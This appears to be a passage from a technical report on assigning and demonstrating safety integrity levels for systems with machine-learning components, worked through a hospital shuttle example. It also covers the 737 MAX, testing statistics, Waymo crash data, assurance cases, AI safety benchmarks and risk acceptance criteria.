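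If the shuttle fails to brake for a patient, severity is S3 because many patients are frail, and controllability is C3 because nobody is at the wheel and the remote supervisor is too slow. Exposure depends on how the analyst describes the situation. The shuttle drives near pedestrians on every trip, which is E4 and leads to ASIL D. But somebody steps into its path only ten times a year, which an analyst could rate E2, and the total of 8 then gives ASIL B. Both descriptions are true. ISO 26262 warns against dividing situations so finely that the level drops inappropriately, but it cannot give an exact limit.

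A QM rating for malfunctions can also mislead, because a learned component can cause harm even when it works as built. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm examined a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated the hazard of the feature switching on by mistake as QM because the driver remained responsible for the car. But perception could wrongly classify a road as suitable without any part malfunctioning, and the driver would then let go when the car still needed steering. A separate analysis of such performance limits found that severe injuries were possible. The example is partly hypothetical, since they assumed that the remaining risk was too high.

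### Aviation levels and the 737 MAX

Aviation engineers start from the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. This effect determines both the permitted failure rate and the development assurance level, which runs from A to E.

| Worst effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
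| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, a much busier crew, perhaps injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D |
| None | No limit | E |

Everything in this table depends on rating the effect correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, conventional software without AI, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared to be too high. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor for the angle between the nose and the airflow. During development, Boeing increased how far one activation could move the tail surface, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the rating. In October 2018 and March 2019,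 false readings from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on two aircraft while the crews were dealing with several other warnings. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The permitted rates for a major and a catastrophic failure differ by a factor of 10,000, but the difference in design rules mattered more in this case. Regulators do not certify an airliner in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. The stricter software development required at level A would have helped less, because the program did what Boeing had specified, and better-tested code would still have pushed the nose down. Boeing's corrected version compares two sensors and acts only once per event.

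Boeing's assumption about its pilots had the same effect as a favourable controllability rating. If the hospital assumed that its remote supervisor would always stop the shuttle in time, it could change the controllability rating from C3 to C1, and the braking function would fall from ASIL D to ASIL B without any change to the vehicle.

### Failure rates and rigour

Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software developers meet a SIL by applying increasingly rigorous techniques, not by measuring random failures as hardware makers do. ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods, such as coding rules, design reviews and types of test, and the ASIL determines how strongly it recommends them. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this approach relies on rigour to make the error rate acceptable rather than focusing on measuring it.

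DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level A, someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them, compared with 2 at level D. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if an object is near and the shuttle is moving", testers would have to vary the distance and the movement separately.

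The usual objection to these lists is that nobody has shown that a given amount of rigour produces a given failure rate. DO-178C itself cautions that developing software to a certain level does not imply a failure rate. An experiment to establish the link would need the failure rates of many programs at each level, and at the upper levels these are too low to measure, as Butler and Finelli argued. A simple comparison of programs in service would not settle the matter either, because engineers try to keep the most critical functions simple, and those programs might fail less often even if the extra rigour contributed nothing.

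Airliner software has a good safety record, and its accidents, like the MCAS crashes, have generally come from bad requirements. This record is decent evidence that the whole practice works, but it does not show that level A software fails a hundred times less often than level B software. The hospital should therefore require SIL 3 methods for a guard that needs SIL 3, but it should not put 0.0005 into its injury estimate just because the developers followed those methods.

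The third edition of IEC 61508 should make this confusion less likely. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the new edition clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" a component has achieved. Systematic capability is a measure of confidence that the component is sufficiently free of design faults for a given SIL.

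### Splitting a level between parts

Developing everything to the highest level is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows engineers to split an ASIL between redundant parts. This is called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become one part at C and one at A, two parts at B, or one part at D and one at QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the total stays the same. Aviation has a similar rule that sometimes allows two independent parts at level B to replace one at level A.

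Decomposition requires the parts to be sufficiently independent. Engineers must show that no shared cause can defeat both parts and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Suppose two channels each fail in 2 of 100 demands, which is SIL 1. If their failures were independent, the probability of both failing on a demand would be 0.0004, which is SIL 3. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from shared causes, the beta-factor model puts that probability at about 0.0023, which is only SIL 2. IEC 61508 therefore lets two independent components with the same systematic capability count for just one level more than either has alone. IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes in the third edition.

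The split into D and QM is attractive for learned components because it assigns the full integrity requirement to a conventional monitor. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the same arrangement for SILs, in which the monitor takes over the level originally assigned to the learned component, and the learned component can then count as unrelated to safety. However, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every one of its failure modes.

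One example is a learned program that estimates the charge remaining in a car battery. A conventional monitor checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to keep the battery from overheating uncontrollably. The monitor has more difficulty detecting an estimate that stays at a plausible but wrong value, so the learned program still needs its own tests for such errors.

The shuttle's lidar program protects a person straight ahead whom perception misses, provided there is room to stop. But if perception misreads the edge of the road and the planner steers into a group waiting beside it, the lidar program may react too late because it checks only straight ahead. Perception would then still have to meet some of the safety requirements, and the hospital could not treat it as QM. Using two learned channels at ASIL B would also be difficult, because each would have to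 meet the methods for level B as well as the independence condition. Many of those methods need a specification that nobody can write for a pedestrian.

### Whether 99 per cent accuracy rules out SIL 4

Railways use the hourly column of the SIL table. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train maker Alstom, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) give examples from the Copenhagen Metro. Its doors are SIL 3, and its interlocking, which prevents trains from taking conflicting routes, is SIL 4. A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously about once in 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous operation. They observe that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent and conclude that this falls short of what a SIL requires.

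For the shuttle, the argument would go as follows:

1. SIL 4 allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.
2. A network with 99 per cent accuracy gets 1 image in 100 wrong.
3. At ten images a second it processes 36,000 images an hour, so it makes 360 mistakes an hour.
4. The network therefore exceeds the SIL 4 limit by a factor of 36 billion.

Step 4 compares two different things. Most of the 360 wrong images will show nobody in the shuttle's path. In others the network may take a van for a lorry, which makes no difference to the braking, or a litter bin for a person, which causes a needless stop. Even a missed person may be harmless if the network detects her in the next image, a tenth of a second later. The quantity to compare with the SIL is

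dangerous failures per hour = D × m

where D is the number of times per hour that somebody steps into the path, and m is the chance that perception misses that person until it is too late to stop.

Suppose the shuttle runs for 4,000 hours a year, so that ten people a year make D 0.0025 per hour, and each person comes into view 14 metres ahead. The shuttle needs eight metres to stop, which leaves six metres, or about ten images, to detect the person. If the errors in successive images are independent, the probability that perception misses the person in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and the shuttle meets SIL 4 by a very large margin. If an error always lasts for the whole approach, the same 99 per cent accuracy makes m 0.01 and the rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

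Reality is probably much closer to the second case, since ten successive images show the same patient under the same blanket. It may be even worse, because the 99 per cent is an average over all images, most of them easy, and perception might miss 1 in 10 of the people who step out. So Alstom's engineers are probably right that such a network cannot reach SIL 4 on its own, but its accuracy alone does not prove this.

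Morikawa and Matsubara turn the calculation round to find out how good a learned component must be. They adapt a formula from a technical specification for safety sensors:

P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that the component's output is safe when it is needed, and L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour. For the shuttle at SIL 4, L/D is 10⁻⁸ / 0.0025, so perception may fail at most 4 of every million times somebody steps out. At SIL 2, it may fail at most 400 of every million times. If a component were needed ten times as often, its permitted probability of failure on each occasion would be a tenth as high.

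Their example is a learned distance measurement whose errors follow a bell curve. At SIL 3 they require all but 25 in a billion measurements to fall within the safe range, which must therefore extend about 5.6 standard deviations either side of the correct value. This is a sensible way to treat measurement noise, but recording a patient as a trolley is a different kind of error, and a bell curve fitted to ordinary measurement errors doesn't show how often it happens.

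### How current documents grade learned components

Several documents try to fit learned components into these schemes, and they grade different things.

| Document or sector | What it grades | Most recent status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | How a system uses AI, and how far known methods can assure it | Published in 2024 as guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Will set requirements to go with the guidance | Part 3 at committee draft stage in April 2026 |
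| IEC 61508, third edition | Safety functions, by SIL | Final vote closed on 13 November 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No scale of its own; works with ASILs | Published in December 2024 |
| European aviation guidance | How people and the AI share authority | First formal proposal in November 2025 |
| Railways | Safety functions, by SIL | AI only in functions that are not safety-critical |

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a national edition identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, grades the use of AI from A to D. On the shuttle, the levels would look like this:

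- Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system. Perception is at A1 if the safety claim relies on it to trigger the brakes. A network that only checks the lidar for dirt, without making automated decisions, is at A2.
- Level B covers AI used only during development, such as a program that generates test scenes.
- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a safety system has to act.
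- Level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two. The passengers' chatbot belongs here.

The guidance also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but additional methods can close the gap. For Class III, no known method would reduce the risk enough. One component can fall into several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I while the trained network is in Class II or III. At levels A to C, the component may learn only during development, so it may not be retrained on the road.

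Level C is meant for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. Placing the planner and its perception there would suit the hospital, because they determine how often the lidar guard has to act. But the hospital's calculation credits the planner with failing only 1 time in 100, and if that figure is wrong, the shuttle misses its target. The hospital can either claim the credit and assure the planner as part of the safety function, or keep the planner at level C and require more of the guard.

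ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to provide the requirements that the guidance lacks. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, describes requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional functions that protect against AI, and for AI used as a development tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* covers Part 3, which contains examples and whose committee draft was open for comment until 11 April 2026. The delay also affects the third edition of IEC 61508, because a draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes Class II technology only in combination with TS 22440, although the final wording may differ. The same draft allows engineers to apply a SIL to the hardware that runs a Class III network, even if the network itself has none.

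For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements ISO 26262. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and its conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its trained models. Engineers derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's. If the AI system cannot meet them, engineers have to change the design around it, for instance by restricting where the vehicle may drive or adding a different kind of sensor. Methods for measuring AI safety are less settled, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* gives June 2026 as the start of work on an international report about them.

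The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority it has. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person as a team, and at Level 3 it acts on its own, with or without supervision. Limits on how often the AI may fail still come from the separate assurance levels. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI Levels 1 and 2. In it, EASA anticipates that learned components will not at first be acceptable at assurance levels A or B, and does not let designers lower a learned component's assurance level by adding redundant parts. EASA published its first formal proposal for detailed AI rules in November 2025.

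Railways remain the most restrictive. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that operators use AI to predict when track equipment will need maintenance, but not for safety-critical tasks such as detecting an obstacle on the line. They also mention a 1991 rule-based expert system for interlocking, which engineers could accept because they could read and understand its rules. The IET, a British engineering institution, concludes in its guide *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that developers will need alternative safety arguments for learned components, because the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those the standards recommend.

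## Showing that a required level has been reached

The hospital's injury target allows the shuttle's guard to fail in at most 1 of 200 demands. If the supplier says its guard is better than that, the obvious way to check is to test it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that after any major system failure, the press and public first complain that the makers did not test enough. Testing can come close to settling the matter for a target of 1 in 200, but it would take too long for the targets that apply to aircraft and cars.

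### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the guard fails with probability p whenever somebody steps into the shuttle's path, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound for p, testers look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np ≈ 3, or

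p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per trial, p, is no higher than about 3/n. The hospital therefore needs 600 failure-free staged crossings to support a claim that p is no higher than 1 in 200. If the guard fails once, the hospital needs about 950 crossings in total.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 342 years. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weaker standard, but it still requires an impossible amount of testing. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has a chance of roughly n/(n + t) of running for another t hours without failure, so its chance of lasting another n hours is about 50%. Showing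 even a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years.

These figures also assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. To meet this assumption, testers have to reproduce the real surroundings, stage each kind of scene in the right proportion and judge every result correctly. Nobody can do this perfectly for traffic, so *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) treats a measured failure rate as only a proxy for the failure rate in real use.

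The proxy can be badly wrong. In an earlier example, a perception system missed half the people who crossed in hard scenes. They made up 2 of every 100 people, so it missed 1 person in 100 overall. If the test designer stages only one hard scene in every thousand, the same system will miss about 1 person in 2,000. It would then get through 600 crossings without a failure about three times in four, and its makers would claim a miss rate of 1 in 200 when the real rate is 1 in 100.

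### Road deaths and robotaxi mileage

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Showing a modest improvement on human drivers would take billions of miles.

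Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven about that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, it reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Its taxis had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance.

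Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined part of this record in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of 736 crashes to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles.

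IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, where Waymo claims a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. The figures need not contradict each other, but quoting either without its method could mislead. Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

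The evidence on injuries is strong, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports up to 2024, but *Data*, an article on an Arizona news site, describes one from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. This death counts even if the taxi did nothing wrong, because human crash statistics also include blameless drivers. Even if it was the only death, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none over that distance about one time in five by chance. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths plausible, but the figures are not enough to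 show one.

Critics also question the comparison itself. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that new cars with expensive sensors will look good beside a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo can partly answer this with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its taxis had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity and play down strange individual failures. This is also a fair concern for a shuttle, which could have a low average injury rate even if all the injuries fell on people in wheelchairs.

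None of these miles count as evidence for the hospital, whose shuttle has other software, other sensors and frailer people in front of it.

### Confidence from examining the design

Airliners meet a target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours without having been tested for 342,000 years. Engineers examine the design and construction until they are confident that the system contains few or no faults, and then use a feasible amount of testing to support that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to combine that confidence with test results using conservative Bayesian inference. The method is Bayesian because engineers start from a stated degree of belief and update it with test results, and conservative because they assume the worst about everything their stated belief leaves open.

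Suppose they are 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults. They say nothing about how often it would fail if it did have one, so the calculation uses whichever failure rate λ gives the least comforting answer. In a simplified version, after n hours without failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) ≥ min over λ of [0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ(n+t))] / [0.95 + 0.05e^(−λn)]

If a system has run for n hours without failure and we had 95 per cent prior confidence in its design, the chance of another 10n hours without failure (t = 10n) is about 96 per cent, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby call it likely. Without the prior confidence, the chance would be only n/(n + 10n), or 9 per cent.

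They then extend the claim year by year. A new system needs a billion failure-free hours over the lifetime of the whole fleet, but only a few copies run in its first year, so confidence in 100,000 failure-free hours may be enough. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, which one shuttle running 4,000 hours a year could complete in two and a half years and ten shuttles in three months. If the first 100,000 hours pass without a failure, they support a claim of a million hours for the next period, and five such tenfold steps lead from the 10,000 hours of testing to a billion.

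Each step assumes that the future will resemble the past, an assumption the engineers have to justify separately. If a failure occurs, they have to investigate it and correct the fault, as aviation authorities require after incidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which such repairs greatly improve long-run safety, even if some are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime.

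Nearly all the confidence in this calculation comes from the first premise. Even without testing, the engineers would be 95 per cent sure of never seeing a failure. If they were only 50 per cent confident in the design, the guaranteed chance of another 10n hours without failure would fall from 96 to about 60 per cent. If they knew that the system had faults, it would fall to zero, because their stated belief would not rule out a fault that is about to cause a failure.

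A learned component is usually in that last position, because its developers have watched it make mistakes. To justify the 95 per cent, engineers would also have to show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything extra in the program is harmless. The premise is realistic for the lidar guard's program, but perception has no full specification. The hospital must use the 3/n rule for perception instead, which can support a claim of 1 in 100 with 300 representative crossings but will never support one in a billion.

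### The risk to early users

Koopman objects to extending a claim year by year. As Bloomfield and Rushby report his view, the method is unsound if it rests on tests and accumulated experience alone, but acceptable if the engineers begin with justified confidence in the design. Even then, it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, since the engineers need to be confident of one year without failure in the first year and two in the second, so the failure probability they estimate for each year has to fall. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the method ethical, because the initial risk is already tolerable and experience then reduces the estimate further.

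Their reply holds only if the first year's risk would have been acceptable even if it had never fallen. Otherwise the hospital would be using its first patients to find out whether the shuttle is safe for later ones. The shuttle's true failure rate may be the same in both years, since only the engineers' knowledge has changed. But the people who cross the road in the first year bear most of the risk that the engineers were wrong, and most of them will not have agreed to it.

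### An assurance case for the guard

The hospital now has braking tests, code reviews, staged crossings and a hazard analysis, and somebody has to show how they fit together. An assurance case does this with claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument explains why the lower claims and the evidence are enough to establish the claim above them. When the top claim concerns safety, engineers often call the assurance case a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues say is for a specific application in a defined operating environment.

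For the shuttle's guard, the top claim could be that, on the campus roads and at up to 20 km/h, the guard fails to prevent a collision in at most 1 of 200 cases in which somebody is in the shuttle's path and there is room to stop. Five lower claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Braking at the set distance stops the shuttle in time | Braking tests on dry, wet and leaf-covered roads |
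| 2. The program orders braking whenever the lidar reports an object within that distance | Line-by-line review and software tests |
| 3. A working lidar misses at most 1 person in 250 | Staged crossings with people standing, sitting and lying down |
| 4. The guard is out of action at most a thousandth of the time | Regular tests and repair records |
| 5. No other component can block or cancel the braking | Wiring diagrams and tests with deliberately introduced faults |

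The argument is that the guard can fail only through a wrong rule, a program that departs from the rule, a missed person, a broken part or a blocked command. Claims 3 and 4 allow failure probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001, which add up to the permitted 0.005.

Writing the case out shows that silent breakdowns can use up most of the allowance, which 600 failure-free crossings would have hidden. With monthly tests, the breakdowns assumed earlier put the guard out of action about 0.4 per cent of the time. That leaves only about 0.0008 for missed people, and the hospital would need about 3,600 failure-free crossings to show that the guard stays within it. With weekly tests, breakdowns use up only 0.001, and 750 failure-free crossings are enough.

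The argument is also the most likely place for a mistake. The lidar program checks only straight ahead, so the five claims don't cover the case where the shuttle turns towards someone standing beside the road. More evidence for the claims in the table would not reveal that gap, so a reviewer has to notice it.

### AMLAS and the perception network

Perception needs a case of its own for whatever credit the hospital gives it. The University of York developed a method for this called AMLAS, or Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, and each produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

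1. Scoping. The team states which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component has to help meet, and in which system and surroundings. This depends on a hazard analysis of the whole shuttle, which the team must already have.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns these into terms that it can measure. Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement that is too superficial. Someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden, and how many images in a row the network may get wrong before the vehicle does something unsafe.
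3. Data. The team specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the shuttle this means enough wheelchair users, hospital beds and people under blankets.
4. Learning. Developers train the network, test it on their own data and record the reasons for their choices.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the network on data that the developers have not seen.
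6. Deployment. Engineers install the network in the shuttle, check that it works with the other components and arrange to monitor whether the assumptions still hold.

When the team finds a failure at one stage, it goes back to an earlier one. If the verifiers find that the network fails to detect people on beds, the fault may lie in the training, the data or a requirement that didn't mention beds.

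AMLAS is useful mainly because it makes a team state assumptions it would otherwise leave implicit. The stage 5 results are still subject to the same statistical limits as any other test results.

### Indicators in service

Some of the claims in an assurance case are predictions, which the hospital can check once the shuttle is running. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that must never hit a pedestrian, with the supporting claim that it stays at least one metre away from them. Collisions are too rare to provide much evidence, but passes closer than a metre may happen every week. If one vehicle has too many of them, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the fault is probably in the design or the assurance case. UL 4600, a US safety standard for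 autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

The guard's interventions are a good indicator for the shuttle. The hospital estimates that the guard will have to save somebody only once in ten years. Suppose it does so three times in the first year. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 6,500, so the figures for the planner or the pedestrians are almost certainly wrong, even though nobody has been hurt.

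Indicators can also miss dangerous events. If the shuttle measures its distance from pedestrians with the same perception system it uses to drive, anyone that system fails to detect will be missing from the count, however close the shuttle came. The hospital should instead measure the distances using the lidar's raw data or fixed cameras along the road.

### Updates and retraining

Three months after opening, the supplier retrains the perception network to recognise hospital beds better. The new network is a different function and may have become worse at something else, so the old crossings are no longer direct evidence about it. The evidence about the brakes, the lidar program and the cables is still valid, provided the update did not change them. The team has to repeat most of the AMLAS stages for the network and check every part of the guard's case that relies on assumptions about the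 network.

Frequent updates also prevent experience from accumulating. With four versions a year, each one runs for about 1,000 hours and encounters two or three people who step into its path. The hospital might combine the records of all versions, as Waymo does in its crash statistics because a single version has driven too few miles for a meaningful result. But the combined result is an average across versions, and the newest version could be worse than that average. Waymo assesses each release before putting it on the road, and uses the crash statistics as a later check on that process rather than as grounds for approval.

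McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineering has historically concentrated on the decision to deploy a system and examined updates less closely. That habit suits a component that changes every few years. A company draft in *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes that the approving body agree in advance how far a component may change before it needs a new approval, as the US medical regulator already does for some devices. The draft reports no trials, but it usefully distinguishes a fault in the system from a change in its surroundings. If the hospital opens a dementia ward beside the route, the shuttle's software stays the same while the people around it change. Nothing in the shuttle has broken, so instead of repairing it, the hospital has to test it again under the new conditions or move the route.

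### Benchmarks for AI models

Developers of general-purpose models depend heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81 per cent test only for already identified risks and 79 per cent reduce the result to a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

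A benchmark pass rate does not measure the probability of harm in use. If a model refuses all 500 dangerous requests in a benchmark, its makers can claim, by the 3/n rule, that it would answer no more than 0.6 per cent of such requests. This bound applies only to requests like those in the benchmark, and an attacker will avoid such requests. The benchmark also does not measure how often people make dangerous requests or how much damage an answer would do.

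Yu and colleagues suggest correcting for the first of these:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of such requests in real use

In their example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. In a public collection of real conversations, hateful requests were nearly three times as common as requests about self-harm. So although the two refusal rates are similar, the model would answer about one self-harm request and about seven hateful ones in every 100,000 queries.

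This is a clear improvement, but it still counts answers without measuring the harm they cause. One answer about self-harm could do more damage than seven insults, so Yu and colleagues also want developers to weight likelihood by severity. They ask for statements of what each benchmark leaves out and for more open-ended searches for unknown failures. Bloomfield and Rushby complain more broadly that much work on AI assurance concerns general quality without fully considering a specific system and its hazards.

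### Looking for reasons to disbelieve

An assurance case can avoid all these faults and still mislead, because the people who write it want it to succeed. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this bias because engineers must show that a system is safe, whereas in a hazard analysis they look for ways it could be dangerous.

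In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger from fuel close to a hot pipe. He recommended shorter documents that the operators themselves could understand, and wanted to rename them "risk cases".

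Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, offer a remedy that keeps the format. Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to argue against the case and record each doubt next to the claim it threatens. The authors must then answer the doubt with evidence, change the design or withdraw the claim. The aim is to examine the case so thoroughly that no credible new information would overturn it. A reviewer of the shuttle's guard might write that all 750 crossings were in dry weather, or that the volunteers who lay in the road knew where the lidar was. To answer the first doubt, the authors would have to add crossings in the rain or keep the shuttle parked when it is wet.

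There is little experimental evidence that assurance cases or such reviews prevent accidents. How useful a review is depends largely on who does it. An engineer whose employer loses the contract if the guard fails has a reason to stop looking early, so the hospital should choose and pay the reviewers itself and ask them for the strongest case against the shuttle.

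## How safe is safe enough

The hospital's reviewers can check whether the shuttle's guard fails in at most 1 of 200 demands, but that limit comes from a target of 0.00005 serious injuries a year, which nobody has yet justified. Every integrity level depends on a choice of this kind. Burton begins the assurance of a learned component by defining "acceptably safe", and notes that the car standard ISO 21448 requires numerical acceptance criteria for each safety goal. Engineers can convert such a criterion into a permitted failure rate, but they have no special authority over the social choice of how much risk porters and patients should bear so that others can reach the clinic more easily.

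### Four criteria

To compare the usual criteria, the hospital needs an estimate of deaths from all the shuttle's hazards. The corrected estimate for people who step into its path was 0.002 serious injuries a year. If one in ten of these injuries is fatal, and other hazards, such as falls inside the shuttle, add half as many deaths, the shuttle causes 0.0003 deaths a year, or about one every 3,300 years. If a third of this risk falls on 20 porters who cross the route all day, each porter has a 5 in a million chance of being killed by the shuttle in any year.

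British safety law relies on the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, added numerical bounds in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1,000 in a million for workers and above 100 in a million for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

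The porters' risk is in the middle range, so the hospital has to look for further precautions. Suppose that slowing the shuttle to 10 km/h beside the ambulance bay would cost £3,000 over ten years and prevent 0.001 deaths in that time. At £2 million for each death prevented, roughly the value that British government departments use, the benefit is £2,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the slower speed, but under ALARP the hospital must adopt it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no fixed multiple, but evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggested factors of 2 to 10 for risks to the public.

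The French criterion, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new transport system to be, overall, at least as safe as the comparable system it replaces. The new system may be less safe in one respect if it makes up for this in another. France applies a version of this rule to automated road transport. DGITM (2022), a report by the French transport ministry, gives accident rates per kilometre for motorway driving and urban public transport that can serve as the comparison, but warns that these rates are inseparable from the method and data behind them. If the hospital now runs a minibus with a driver, and the minibus causes 0.0002 deaths a year, the shuttle may cause no more than that. If patients have always walked, the right comparison is much less clear.

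The German rule of minimum endogenous mortality, described in the European railway standard EN 50126, limits the risk to each individual. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children aged about 5 to 15, and puts their yearly risk of death from technical causes such as transport and machinery at 200 in a million. A new system must not raise this figure noticeably. Assuming a person encounters about 20 technical systems, each may add 10 in a million. Children's death rates in Germany have since fallen well below the starting figure, so an updated calculation would give a stricter limit.

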